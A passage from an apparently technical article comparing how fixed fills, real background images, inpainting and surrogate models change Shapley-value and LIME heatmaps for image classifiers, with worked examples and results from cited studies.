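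Uniform noise gives each hidden pixel a random colour, so no image colour consistently matches the fill. In any single draw, some pixels still match by chance and score near zero, which leaves speckles on the heatmap. Averaging over several draws removes the speckles but requires running the model for each draw.

Gaussian noise centred on the photograph's own colours hides very little when it is weak and approaches uniform noise as it gets stronger. In a linear model, a fill whose average equals the pixel's original value gives scores that average about zero, even for pixels with large weights. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest that this kind of noise makes maps smoother because it breaks the correlation between neighbouring pixels, so the network can't use one pixel of a patch in place of the others. They conclude that there are many possible fills and no "best" one.

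A low output for the fill isn't enough to decide which fill to use either. Schut and colleagues tested black, white, the average colour, uniform noise and a blurred copy as fills on a photograph of a toucan, a bird with a black region and an almost white one. They used a fast approximation of the fixed-fill Shapley value. The classifier, a ResNet-50, gave every fill a "toucan" probability below 0.5 percent, so all five maps had nearly the same total to divide, but they still looked different.

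No fill can be neutral for every class, because the classifier's probabilities must add up to one. In SHAP's notebook, the classifier gives one of the 1,000 classes a probability of 20 percent when the photograph is completely masked.

### Crossword puzzles and mazes

Colour blindness comes from how the scores are calculated, so it would occur even if the classifier handled every filled image sensibly. Jain and colleagues showed that classifiers often don't, and named this problem missingness bias. They took 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, divided each into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and removed the patches step by step, either at random or in order of salience.

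They compared two networks of similar size, ResNet-50 and ViT-S. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. It needs a complete rectangle of pixels, so they painted the missing patches black. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which turns each patch into a separate token, so they dropped the missing patches' tokens and needed no fill.

With half the patches black, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, among them "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. The network was apparently classifying the mask, since a grid with scattered black squares looks a bit like a crossword.

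ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were blacked out first, which suggests that the black squares caused the changes, rather than the lost content. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated in meaning to the old ones. ViT-S's predictions changed only after much more of the image was black, and the new class was usually related to the old one.

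That comparison changes both the network and the method of removal, so Jain and colleagues also tried black patches on ViT-S. The network still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, though more than it did with dropped tokens. At least part of the difference therefore comes from the type of network.

They repeated the experiment in many other settings:

- **Other fills.** The dataset's average colour, one random colour per image and a random colour per pixel all gave results close to those for black. Blur reduced the bias but did not remove it.
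- **Other shapes.** Patches from 14 to 56 pixels wide all caused bias, with a weaker effect for the largest. Superpixels caused it too.
- **Other networks.** ResNet-18, Inception v3, VGG-16 and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks behaved much like the standard ResNet-50.
- **Other data.** On small CIFAR-10 images, enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, ResNet-50 again changed its predictions sooner. In 21,634 MS-COCO photographs with people in them, blacking out the people changed ResNet-50's predictions about other objects more often than dropping the same areas did for the transformer.

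### Eight colours, 28 pairs of maps

Jain and colleagues used LIME to see how this affects explanations. LIME is closely related to Kernel SHAP, but it doesn't force the scores to add up to a fixed total.

They made LIME maps with eight fill colours, setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they measured the overlap between the top-scoring patches, averaged over 10,000 photographs. For ResNet-50, the overlap was only slightly higher than for random maps. For scale, two random selections of 20 patches out of 196 share about two on average.

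Some of the disagreement may be sampling noise. LIME had 1,000 masks for 196 patches, about five per patch, and none of the 28 pairs compares two runs with the same colour. But a second experiment also suggests that the maps contained little information. Jain and colleagues masked the patches that ResNet-50's own LIME map ranked highest and counted how often the prediction changed. It changed about as often when they chose the patches from a random map or from the transformer's map. Another method, which learns a mask for each image, did no better than random on ResNet-50.

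On a grid of 196 patches, about 60 percent of Kernel SHAP's random masks hide at least a quarter of the image. With a quarter hidden, ResNet-50's new predictions were already mostly irrelevant.

The Shapley calculation prevents one kind of bias from changing the ranking of the patches. If black patches lower the output by an amount that depends only on how many there are, every patch gets the same share of the effect, because each is equally likely to come at any position in a random order. If covering all 196 patches lowered the output by 0.196 through this bias, each patch's value would rise by 0.001. Bias can reorder the patches only if it depends on which ones are black, for example because they form a grid or cut across an outline.

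### When the fill matters less

Training on masked images helps. After Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out at random, it kept its predictions for much longer as patches were removed, and its LIME maps became clearly better than random. But the retrained network is a different model, so its heatmaps may not apply to the one the user wanted to explain.

Working with medical images, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found that transformers have the problem too when the patches are black. One transformer correctly predicted "tumor" for a brain scan, then switched to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant areas and left the tumour in view. Their correction, which needs less computation, leaves the network unchanged and adds a linear adjustment to its logits. They train the adjustment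 so that predictions for masked images match those for the full images, ideally with a separate adjustment for each proportion of hidden patches.

This adjustment removed much of the bias, so much of that bias must be a regular shift from some classes to others. It also improved the rankings that LIME and SHAP produced for brain scans, judged by how well the top-ranked patches alone preserved the model's confidence. Filling with the average colour gave inconsistent results. The objection to retraining applies here too, but less strongly, because the heatmap explains the network plus its adjustment.

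Schut and colleagues used deletion scores to compare their five fills on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs. By that measure, maps made with the average colour, noise and blur were similar, while maps made with black and white differed most. Choosing between grey and blur may therefore matter less than choosing between black and white.

*OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) used simulated physical fields instead of photographs. Switching from a zero fill to the mean barely changed how faithful the scores were to the model, but the two sets of scores did not necessarily correlate, so two maps can do similarly well on the same test and highlight different places.

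*TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) tests an estimator for graph data with a mean, a zero and an all-ones fill. With each fill, the estimates came very close to the exact Shapley values, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.976, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. This doesn't show that the fill is unimportant, because each estimate was compared with the exact values for the same fill. The exact values for the three fills could still be far apart.

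### Reporting the fill with the map

Defenders of a fixed fill reply that changing the fill changes the question, so users should publish the fill with the map, as Stiller and colleagues recommend. This deals well with colour blindness, because a reader who knows that the fill was black also knows that black areas could not register as important.

Naming the fill in the caption is a weaker answer to missingness bias. The caption describes a comparison between two images, the photograph and the fill, but the scores come mostly from thousands of partly covered images in between. If the classifier labels those images as crossword puzzles, naming the fill doesn't correct the scores.

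A useful caption includes the fill's colour on the original pixel scale, or the width of the blur, and the model's output for the fill alone. Adding a second map with a contrasting fill to check the first only doubles the number of runs. A region that ranks high with both black and white is less likely to owe its score to the fill. Averaging the two maps loses this check. In a linear model, the averaged map also matches the map from a mid-grey fill, so mid-grey pixels always score zero.

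## The case for filling with real background images

A fixed fill compares the photograph with one other image. A background set compares it with many, usually taken from the classifier's training data. For each mask, the marginal fill pastes the visible pixels onto all K background images and averages the outputs:

$$v(S)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S,\,b^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

Each composite takes all its hidden pixels from the same background image, in their original positions, so the covered part of a dog photograph shows part of a real kitchen or beach. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) contrasts this with an older method, QII, which draws every missing feature separately. On an image, QII would fill the hidden area with speckle, because each pixel there could come from a different photograph.

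When nothing is visible, v is the model's average output over the background images. For an accurate classifier and a balanced background sample, that average is about 0.1 per class with ten digits and about 0.001 with 1,000 classes. All classes therefore start with about the same score, whereas a single artificial fill can give one class a higher starting score.

### A heatmap made of many heatmaps

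Merrick and Taly prove that the Shapley values for a background set are the average of the Shapley values for each background image used alone. This follows from the additivity axiom, because the value function is an average over the background images. A heatmap made with 100 background images is therefore the average of 100 fixed-fill heatmaps.

Filling with real background images largely avoids a problem with a single fill colour, which gives a score of zero to any pixel that already matches it. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a certain pixel is mid-grey and 0 if it is black or white, and the pixel is mid-grey in the photograph. A mid-grey fill gives that pixel a score of zero. With one black and one white background image, hiding the pixel lowers the output to 0 in both cases, so the pixel gets the full score of 1.

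With real background images as the fill, empty space can also get credit. A black fill leaves the gap on the left of a 3 unchanged, so the gap gets no credit, but a fill taken from an 8 puts strokes there and closes it. *Exploring SHAP explanations for image classification*, a 2021 write-up, quotes SHAP's own digit example, in which the blank middle of a 0 counts towards "zero" and the open top of a 4 separates it from a 9. In the write-up's maps for an 8, the blank spaces inside the top loop and on both sides of the waist count towards "eight". These maps come from DeepExplainer, a faster SHAP estimator for neural networks that also uses a background set.

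Filling with real background images can still give a score of zero to pixels that the model uses. This happens when a pixel has the same value in the photograph and in every background image, as corner pixels in digit images usually do. In a linear model, the score is the pixel's weight times the difference between its value and its background average, so a pixel of average brightness scores zero even if no background image has that brightness there. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, accept this result, arguing that a feature at its average does not help to explain why the output differs from the average output.

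Averaging can also hide a strong effect. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of 210 bike rentals in one hour. The hour of the day had the largest score of the five features in over 60 percent of the comparisons with a single background case, but its average score was only 3 because its positive and negative scores cancelled out. A patch of snow could disappear from a "wolf" heatmap in the same way if it raised the output against some backgrounds and lowered it against others.

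Merrick and Taly recommend looking at the spread of the separate scores before relying on the average. Kernel SHAP needs no extra model runs for this if every background image gets the same masks, because the software can keep the outputs apart and solve one regression for each image. The average of these maps matches the usual map, except when shap converts averaged probabilities to log-odds.

### Averaging the outputs or the images

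Using the average background image as a single fill takes less computation, but it changes the scores of a nonlinear model. Suppose a model multiplies the brightness of two pixels, f = x₁x₂, and both pixels are 1 in the photograph. The background set has two images, with pixel values (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the average image is (0.5, 0.5).

| Visible pixels | Average of the two outputs | Output with the average image as fill |
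|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of each pixel** | **0.5** | **0.375** |

The difference comes from the first row. The model outputs 0 for both background images, because each has a black pixel. The average image has two half-bright pixels, so the model outputs 0.25, and the heatmap's values sum to only 0.75.

The average of many photographs shows almost nothing. Sarpong and Commey note that the mean of ImageNet is a uniform grey, so using it as the fill is the same as filling with plain grey.

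*A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) compares several backgrounds using 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and a neural network with 98 percent accuracy. For each background, Hentschel calculated how far the network's average output over the background was from its average output over the training data, on a standardised scale. The distance was 2.13 for a black image, 0.83 for the mean image and 0.27 for 100 random training images. The mean image is therefore a poor substitute for the training data when a user wants to know why an output differs from the average output, although its scores are still exact for a comparison with the mean image itself.

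### Credit only for pixels that the model uses

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal fill with a causal argument. They distinguish the features of an object in the world from the numbers entered into a model. Two neighbouring pixels may both be bright because the same lamp lights them, but within the model the only causal relation that matters is that the inputs determine the output.

To find the effect of some inputs, then, one should set them to the values in the photograph and let the others vary as they usually do. In the theory of causality developed by Judea Pearl, this is an intervention, written with the word "do":

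$$\mathbb E\bigl[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]=\mathbb E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. Setting one pixel to a bright value does not brighten its neighbours, so the hidden pixels keep their ordinary joint distribution.

Their example, like Sundararajan and Najmi's, has a model that uses only one of two linked inputs. A conditional fill gives the unused input half the credit, while the marginal fill gives it none. If the inputs were neighbouring pixels, a heatmap with a conditional fill would highlight a pixel that the classifier doesn't use.

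Lundberg and Lee presented the marginal fill as an approximation to the conditional one. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal fill was the right definition from the start, and that attempts to improve on it are mistaken.

Janzing and colleagues also compared the marginal and conditional fills on linear models, using simulated data and readings from smartphone sensors, and found smaller errors with the marginal fill. These experiments add little to the argument, because Janzing and colleagues took a feature's correct score to be its weight times its distance from the average. The marginal fill gives exactly that score in a linear model, so the conditional fill was bound to look worse.

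The causal argument doesn't favour real images over a black one either. Merrick and Taly prove that a feature the model ignores scores zero for any set of references, including a single black image. Their argument is against fills that depend on the visible pixels. The case for real images over a fixed colour has to rest on the wider range of comparisons and the more meaningful zero point.

### An 8 against 3s and against all digits

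Changing the background set changes the comparison that the scores explain. Merrick and Taly think users should choose the set deliberately, and cite psychological research in which people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. They suggest, for example, comparing an essay that grading software gave a B+ with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all essays.

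The digits on a digital clock make the effect easy to calculate. Each digit uses up to seven bars, and an 8 uses all of them. Suppose the model outputs 1 for "eight" if all seven bars are lit and 0 otherwise. When the background is a single digit, the Shapley calculation divides the credit equally among the bars that digit lacks. A 3 lacks the two bars on the left, so each gets 0.5, while a 0 lacks only the middle bar, which gets 1. The table assumes a 6 with a top bar, a 7 with three bars and a 9 with a bottom bar.

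| Bar of the 8 | Against 3s | Against 0s | Against all ten digits | Against a blank display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0 | 0.053 | 0.143 |
| Upper left | 0.5 | 0 | 0.145 | 0.143 |
| Upper right | 0 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.143 |
| Middle | 0 | 1 | 0.145 | 0.143 |
| Lower left | 0.5 | 0 | 0.278 | 0.143 |
| Lower right | 0 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.143 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0.078 | 0.143 |
| **Total** | **1** | **1** | **0.9** | **1** |

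All four columns show exact values for the same model and image. Against all ten digits, the lower left bar gets the most credit because six of the other nine digits lack it. The lower right bar gets the least because only the 2 lacks it, although the model's output depends on it just as much. Merrick and Taly describe the same effect in tabular data, where features with common values get too little credit. The total credit is 0.9 because one of the ten background digits is an 8. If every background digit were an 8, there would be no difference to explain and the heatmap would be empty.

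The same reasoning applies to handwritten digits, though they are less tidy. The scores for an 8 should gather on the strokes that close its two loops on the left when the background images are all 3s, and spread over more of the figure when the background includes all digits. Both heatmaps are for the "eight" output, since the class and the background set are chosen separately.

Merrick and Taly found a similar change with real loan data. Their model gave a rejected applicant a risk score of 0.28. Credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00 when the applicant was compared with all applicants, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when the applicant was compared only with accepted ones. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution both times, but anyone using only the first comparison might have concluded that income was irrelevant.

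If the background is the whole training set, the scores explain why the output differs from the average output, but *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that there may be no input with that average output. For example, an accurate digit classifier's output for "eight" is close to 1 for most 8s and close to 0 for most other digits, so hardly any image gets the average of 0.1.

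### Choosing the images

Most users pick background images at random from the training data, or just take the first ones. Geada, Teofili and colleagues (2021), in *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit*, observe that SHAP tutorials commonly use the first 100 training points, and consider these as arbitrary as 100 random ones. The first 100 can be worse than a random sample if the dataset stores its images class by class, because they may all belong to one class. The user has then unknowingly chosen a single class to compare the image against.

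A random sample also represents the classes unevenly. Among 100 random digits, the number of 3s will usually be between 4 and 16, so their weight in the comparison can vary fourfold. Taking ten of each digit avoids this without using more images. With 1,000 classes, any sample of 100 images leaves out at least 900 classes.

Cluster centres from a k-means summary are meant to cover the data with fewer images. The k-means function in shap rounds each value of a centre to one that occurs in the data, but the rounded centre need not be a real image. Kernel SHAP gives larger clusters more weight. When a cluster contains photographs with different layouts, its centre will tend towards blurred grey, so filling with cluster centres is somewhere between filling with real images and filling with the mean image.

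Tests on tabular data give conflicting results on how much the choice of background data matters. Geada and colleagues explained a house-price model with 100 cluster centres, with 100 random rows and with all 16,512 training rows, and got very similar scores. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found large differences for models of credit risk. Cluster centres gave nearly the same scores on every run, but those scores were three to eight times as far from the full-data scores as the ones from random rows, so consistency between runs doesn't show that the scores are accurate.

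In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) choose a small set of real examples that resembles a much larger set as closely as possible. They tested this on images with Expected Gradients, which averages integrated gradients over a background set. Compared with random samples of the same size, the selected images reduced the error by 35 percent on MNIST, 40 percent on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST and 21 percent on CIFAR-10. They tested Kernel SHAP only on tabular data, where the error fell by 38 to 40 percent on four datasets. The error in all these tests is the distance from the scores for a much larger background set, so the method helps users who have already decided that the larger set is the right comparison.

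Hentschel selects images by the model's output instead. The method starts with the 100 training images whose outputs are closest to the average output, then adjusts the selection so that its average output is even closer. On the small digits, this reduced the distance from the average output to 0.16, compared with 0.27 for random images. The method also gives the same heatmap every time, but so does a black fill, and repeatability doesn't show that the comparison is a good one. An accurate classifier is confident about most digits, so images with average outputs for all ten classes are likely to be ambiguous.

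Geada and colleagues generate background cases that have a chosen output, such as equal probabilities for all classes. When they chose the lowest house price in the data as the output, almost all the scores became positive, and each could be read as an improvement on the cheapest houses. Generating background cases is harder for images because they would have to look real.

A background set can also consist of blank images. A hundred black images give the same map as one but require a hundred times as many model evaluations. One black and one white image at least provide two different comparisons.

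There is little evidence that real data always works best. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) tested Kernel SHAP and three other methods on five tabular datasets by replacing the top-ranked features with noise and measuring how much the model's accuracy fell. References based on a sample of the training data did well, but constant values, blur and Gaussian noise were competitive, and no reference was best in every test. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) found only small differences between a zero and an average background in most cases. In the few cases where the difference was large, the average was better. The paper describes the effect of the background set as under-explored.

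### How many background images are enough

If the background images are a random sample, a second sample will give a somewhat different heatmap. The typical error falls with the square root of the number of images, so halving the error takes four times as many images.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, measured these changes on intensive-care records. They trained a small neural network on 31,442 admissions to predict deaths in hospital, then explained its predictions for another 13,476. For each background size from 100 to 1,000, they drew 100 random sets and ran DeepExplainer with each.

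They then divided each ranking of the variables into quarters and compared the rankings for every pair of runs. One score measures whether neighbouring variables appear in exactly the same order, and the other measures whether each quarter contains the same variables. Both equal 1 for identical rankings.

| Background size | Variance of the scores for age | Same order | Same quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
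| 100 | 153.31 | 0.432 | 0.868 |
| 500 | 22.16 | 0.557 | 0.904 |
| 1,000 | 11.21 | 0.644 | 0.924 |

Ten times as many independent background records should reduce the variance about tenfold. The actual reduction ranged from fivefold for heart rate to 23-fold for sodium. Even with 1,000 records, the exact order of the variables often changed. The top and bottom quarters of the ranking were more stable than the middle ones, which is encouraging for heatmaps that highlight only the strongest pixels. But these rankings are steadied by averaging scores over thousands of patients, while a heatmap explains a single image.

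Hwang and colleagues tested single predictions by keeping the model fixed and running Kernel SHAP five times, each time with 100 new background rows. One of their credit datasets has only ten features, so Kernel SHAP could evaluate every mask and the background was the only source of noise. For a transformer model, the top-ranked feature differed in 43 percent of the comparisons between runs. The scores moved very little, but several were so close that a small shift reordered them. On two smaller datasets, the usual top feature stayed first in 96 to 97 percent of runs.

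In a test on images of digits, Hentschel redrew the 100 background images 1,000 times while keeping the network, the explained digits and the masks the same. The scores typically changed by about 10 percent of their usual size. The rank correlation between two maps averaged 0.96, and they shared about nine of their ten strongest pixels, whereas two random selections of ten pixels from 64 would share one or two. This is fairly reassuring for small, centred digits, but photographs vary much more, so 100 of them may be a less representative sample.

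Several other authors tried increasing the size until the results settled:

- *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), on a cement substitute, used Kernel SHAP with 50, 100, 150 and 200 background rows and found negligible differences between the last two. It measured average importance over a test set, which is steadier than a single explanation.
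- *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026), on data from a Hubble camera, found no benefit from more than 250 observations. It reports that SHAP's documentation expects 100 to 1,000 to be adequate.
- *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) worked with images and used half of each batch of 32 as the background for the other half. Larger batches hardly changed the variance, but the result was one number for a whole model and no heatmap.

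None of these numbers carries over safely to a different classifier. Merrick and Taly offer a more direct check, using the separate score that each background image gives a pixel. If s is the standard deviation of those K scores, the 95 percent confidence interval for their average is

$$\bar\phi_i\pm\frac{1.96\,s}{\sqrt K}$$

In the bike example, the interval for the hour of the day ran from −36 to 15 with 100 background cases, so even the sign of its effect was uncertain. Using the full test set narrowed the interval to between 0.0 and 5.1. A digit image has 784 such intervals, and about 39 would be expected to miss the true value by chance. When all the background images share the same masks, the intervals also exclude noise from the masks. For a fixed number of model runs, using more masks leaves fewer runs for background images.

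### Composites unlike any training image

Composites made with real background photographs are still unrealistic. With superpixels as players, a composite is a collage, such as a dog's head above a kitchen worktop, while with single pixels it looks like two photographs showing through each other. The classifier's training data contained no such images, so its outputs for them may be erratic. Choosing better background images does not solve this. Hentschel concedes that even carefully selected ones control only the starting point, and that the images in between need not be realistic.

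Filling with real photographs also adds new objects to the image. If the hidden half of a dog photograph is filled with part of a cat photograph, the "dog" output may fall because the dog is hidden or because a cat is now visible. A grey fill adds no competing object. Competing content is intended when an 8 is filled with parts of 3s to compare the two digits, but a random set of photographs introduces it by chance.

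Defenders of the marginal fill can answer with the causal argument. A classifier gives an output for every possible array of pixels, and the scores describe how that output changes when someone changes the pixels. Whether a camera could have produced the composite is a question about the world, not the classifier. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) makes a similar distinction, favoring the marginal distribution for explaining a model and the conditional one for explaining the system the model belongs to, where impossible combinations of inputs could cause trouble.

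This answer is sound for someone who only wants to know whether the classifier uses a certain pixel at all. But many users want to know how the classifier handled an ordinary photograph, and its outputs on thousands of collages may be a poor guide to that. Collages also have hard edges, so they may cause missingness bias as black squares do. Jain and colleagues did not test pasted photographs as a fill, so their results don't show how large this effect is.

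Background images with a similar layout make the composites more plausible. Half an 8 pasted onto a 3 still looks like handwriting, and a fish pasted onto an empty reef looks more natural than a fish on a lawn. But they also narrow the comparison. If every background image shows water, the water in the photograph will get almost no credit, even if the classifier relies on it to recognise fish.

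## The case for predicting from the visible pixels alone

Suppose a mask hides the left half of a handwritten digit, and the visible half fits either an 8 or a 3. If 60 percent of the digits with that right half are 8s, a good value function should give "eight" about 0.6. A black fill would make the digit look like a 3, and the left half of a random digit would often produce a shape that is no digit at all. The conditional fill aims for the 0.6 by averaging the model's outputs over images that agree with the visible pixels, as in Lundberg and Lee's original definition:

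$$v(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

The conditional fill gives the smallest average squared error of any prediction from the visible pixels. *InstaSHAP* (2025), a paper on faster Shapley estimates, reviews fixed, marginal and conditional fills, then uses the conditional one.

The average is hard to compute because, outside very small datasets, no other training image has exactly the same visible pixels. Some researchers generate plausible content for the hidden area. Others change the model so it can predict from an incomplete image.

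### Painting in the hidden area

An inpainter is a generative network that fills a hole in a photograph to match the surroundings. Chang and colleagues used one in FIDO-CA, a 2019 method that looks for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the classification when the inpainter replaces everything else. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), Agarwal and Nguyen added the same inpainter, DeepFill-v1, to three older methods, including LIME.

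They first tested how well different fills remove an object. They filled in the bird's outline in 1,000 photographs and ran a classifier on the results. The classifier still named the right species in 26.4 percent of the blurred images, 13.3 percent of the grey ones, 8.9 percent of the inpainted ones and 4.4 percent of those filled with noise. Noise removed the bird best, so the argument for inpainting has to rest on realism, where it did clearly better. When LIME filled superpixels with grey, ResNet-50 assigned about a fifth of the images to just three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and a mushroom called hen-of-the-woods. With inpainting, its labels were spread almost evenly over the classes.

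Inpainting also made LIME's heatmaps steadier. The supplement to Agarwal and Nguyen's *Explaining an image classifier's decisions using generative models* reports that the rank correlation between heatmaps made with different random masks rose from 0.57 to 0.67 with 50 superpixels and from 0.16 to 0.38 with 150. However, LIME was steadier with a grey fill on a group of photographs that showed mostly birds and medium-sized objects.

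Agarwal and Nguyen tested the DeepFill-v1 inpainter on 50 bird photographs. When they hid the bird, it produced a believable empty scene. When they kept the bird and hid everything else, it put feathers and beaks into the background. DeepFill-v1 was trained to fill holes from their surroundings, but FIDO-CA requires it to invent a scene around an object. FIDO-CA did worse than Agarwal and Nguyen's best method, which looks for the smallest area to remove.

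With 50 superpixels, about 27 percent of Kernel SHAP's masks show five or fewer, so the inpainter would have the harder task of reconstructing a photograph from a few fragments. If it adds beaks to a background that should contain none, the "bird" output rises because of the added beaks rather than the visible superpixels.

Newer inpainters have similar problems. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) used Stable Diffusion, a text-guided image generator, to repaint important patches as the classifier's second-choice class. It grouped pixels into patches because the generator handles scattered single pixels poorly. It also repainted at most half of each image, because beyond that the generator often added another object. *CLIPAway* (2024), a paper on object removal, found that diffusion models often insert new content, and that GANs, an older kind of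 generator, avoid this but fail to produce realistic backgrounds.

Inpainters differ in what they tend to draw, so a heatmap may partly reflect the choice of inpainter. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), a study of how models describe scenes, addressed this problem by regenerating all its edited images with a second, very different inpainter, and its main finding held. A user of Kernel SHAP could do the same, but it would take time. DeepFill-v1 takes about 0.2 seconds per image on one graphics processor, so with shap's default of 2,148 masks for 50 superpixels, the inpainting alone would take about seven minutes.

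### One guess or an average

*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) objects that an inpainter can leak hidden content. For example, it may redraw a dog's snout that the mask hid. Under the conditional definition this isn't an error, because the rest of the face makes a snout nearly certain and the best prediction should include one. The snout can still get credit in the Shapley calculation from masks that also hide the rest of the face.

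A single inpainted image does not give the conditional average. For the half-hidden digit, an inpainter that always draws the likeliest completion would draw an 8, and the classifier's output for "eight" would be close to 1 instead of 0.6. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (Yi, Kim and colleagues, 2020) makes this criticism of Chang and colleagues, whose inpainter fills each hole in one fixed way. Yi, Kim and colleagues instead trained a network to sample many possible versions of an 8-by-8 patch from the pixels around it, and averaged the classifier's outputs over these samples.

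A photograph used by Yi and colleagues shows why the samples need to look real. A classifier gave the bird in it, a ptarmigan, a probability of 0.44. Replacing a patch of background with random noise lowered this to 0.16, slightly further than replacing part of the bird, which lowered it to 0.19. With realistic samples, changing the background made little difference. However, Yi and colleagues hid one patch at a time, so their sampler could always use the surrounding pixels, whereas most Kernel SHAP masks hide many neighbouring patches together.

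Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, built a generator that can fill in the hidden pixels for any mask. The data manifold in the title is the set of inputs that could really occur, such as images that look like digits. The generator is a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images into short codes and turn codes back into images. A second encoder learns to predict a distribution of likely codes from the visible pixels alone. To compute v(S), the software draws several codes from this distribution, turns each into an image and averages the classifier's outputs.

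### Training a model on incomplete images

Generating the images is unnecessary if a second model, called a surrogate, can learn the average directly. The surrogate is trained to predict the original classifier's output for the full image from a masked version. Many different images look the same once masked, so the surrogate must make the same prediction for all of them. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the classifier's outputs for those images, which is the conditional value function.

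Frye and colleagues compared their generator and a surrogate with the marginal fill by measuring the average squared difference between v(S) and the classifier's output for the full input. This difference can't reach zero, because the hidden part also affects the output, but the true conditional average gives the lowest possible value. One of their datasets, a survey on drug use with ten yes-or-no features, is small enough that they could compute that minimum.

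| Value function | Drug survey | MNIST digits |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal fill | 0.0634 | 0.0448 |
| Generated fills | 0.0536 | 0.0257 |
| Surrogate | 0.0441 | 0.0121 |
| Exact conditional average | 0.0436 | unknown |

The surrogate came very close to the minimum on the survey and clearly did best on the digits. It also needed about a tenth as many model runs as the generator for the same precision. But each classifier needs its own surrogate, while one generator can be reused for every classifier that uses the same data.

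On the digits, the conditional heatmaps showed the handwritten strokes clearly and highlighted a few important empty areas. The marginal heatmaps spread the same total credit more thinly over the digit. Frye and colleagues count this in favour of the conditional version, but its heatmaps could also look cleaner because they credit pixels that the classifier doesn't use.

For photographs, the best-developed surrogates are vision transformers. Jain and colleagues had already treated dropping a patch's token as a more natural way to leave it out than painting it black. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, get the same effect by masking attention. A transformer computes attention weights that determine how much each patch draws on every other patch. Their software sets the attention scores for hidden patches to a large negative number,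 which makes their weights practically zero.

They then fine-tuned the classifier f into a surrogate g by minimising

$$\mathbb E_{x}\,\mathbb E_{S}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f(x)\,\|\,g(x_S)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The KL divergence measures how far the surrogate's class probabilities are from the original model's. As with squared error, the best possible surrogate outputs the average of the original model's probabilities, conditional on the visible patches. For each training image, the number of visible patches was picked at random, with every number equally likely, and then the patches themselves were picked.

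Covert and colleagues tested this on ten ImageNet classes, X-rays of bones and joints, and photographs of pets. With less than a quarter of the patches missing, most methods gave predictions close to those for the full image, even without fine-tuning. With more missing, the methods without fine-tuning became much less accurate. These included attention masking and filling with patches from other random images, which closely resembles the marginal fill. Fine-tuning mattered most, since a network fine-tuned on zeroed patches did about as well as one fine-tuned with masked attention.

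So a transformer's ability to ignore a patch is not enough. If it ignores the left half of the digit, it still may not output 0.6 for the right half, because it wasn't originally trained to express that uncertainty. This matters for Kernel SHAP, which often hides large parts of the image.

### Leaving pixels out of a convolutional network

Balasubramanian and Feizi's layer masking lets a convolutional network, which can't drop tokens, skip hidden areas without retraining. The method carries the mask through the network along with the image. Before each convolution, it fills a narrow band inside the hidden area with averages of the neighbouring visible values, so that the filter doesn't respond to a sudden edge. After each convolution, it updates the mask and discards results that depend only on hidden values. The last averaging step rescales the result to allow for the missing area.

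They removed 16-by-16 patches from ImageNet photographs at random until nothing was left. ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over the whole process, was 58 percent with layer masking, 24 percent with grey fill and 18 percent with black fill. When they removed superpixels instead, the figures were closer together, at 54, 42 and 35 percent.

Layer masking also improved LIME. On 512 photographs, Balasubramanian and Feizi greyed out the 20 patches that LIME ranked highest and measured the classifier's accuracy. A better ranking should lower accuracy more. Accuracy fell to 33 percent for rankings made with layer masking, compared with 61 percent for those made with grey fill and 70 percent for those made with black. They tested all three rankings with grey fill, so a difference in the test fill can't explain the gain. They did not test Kernel SHAP.

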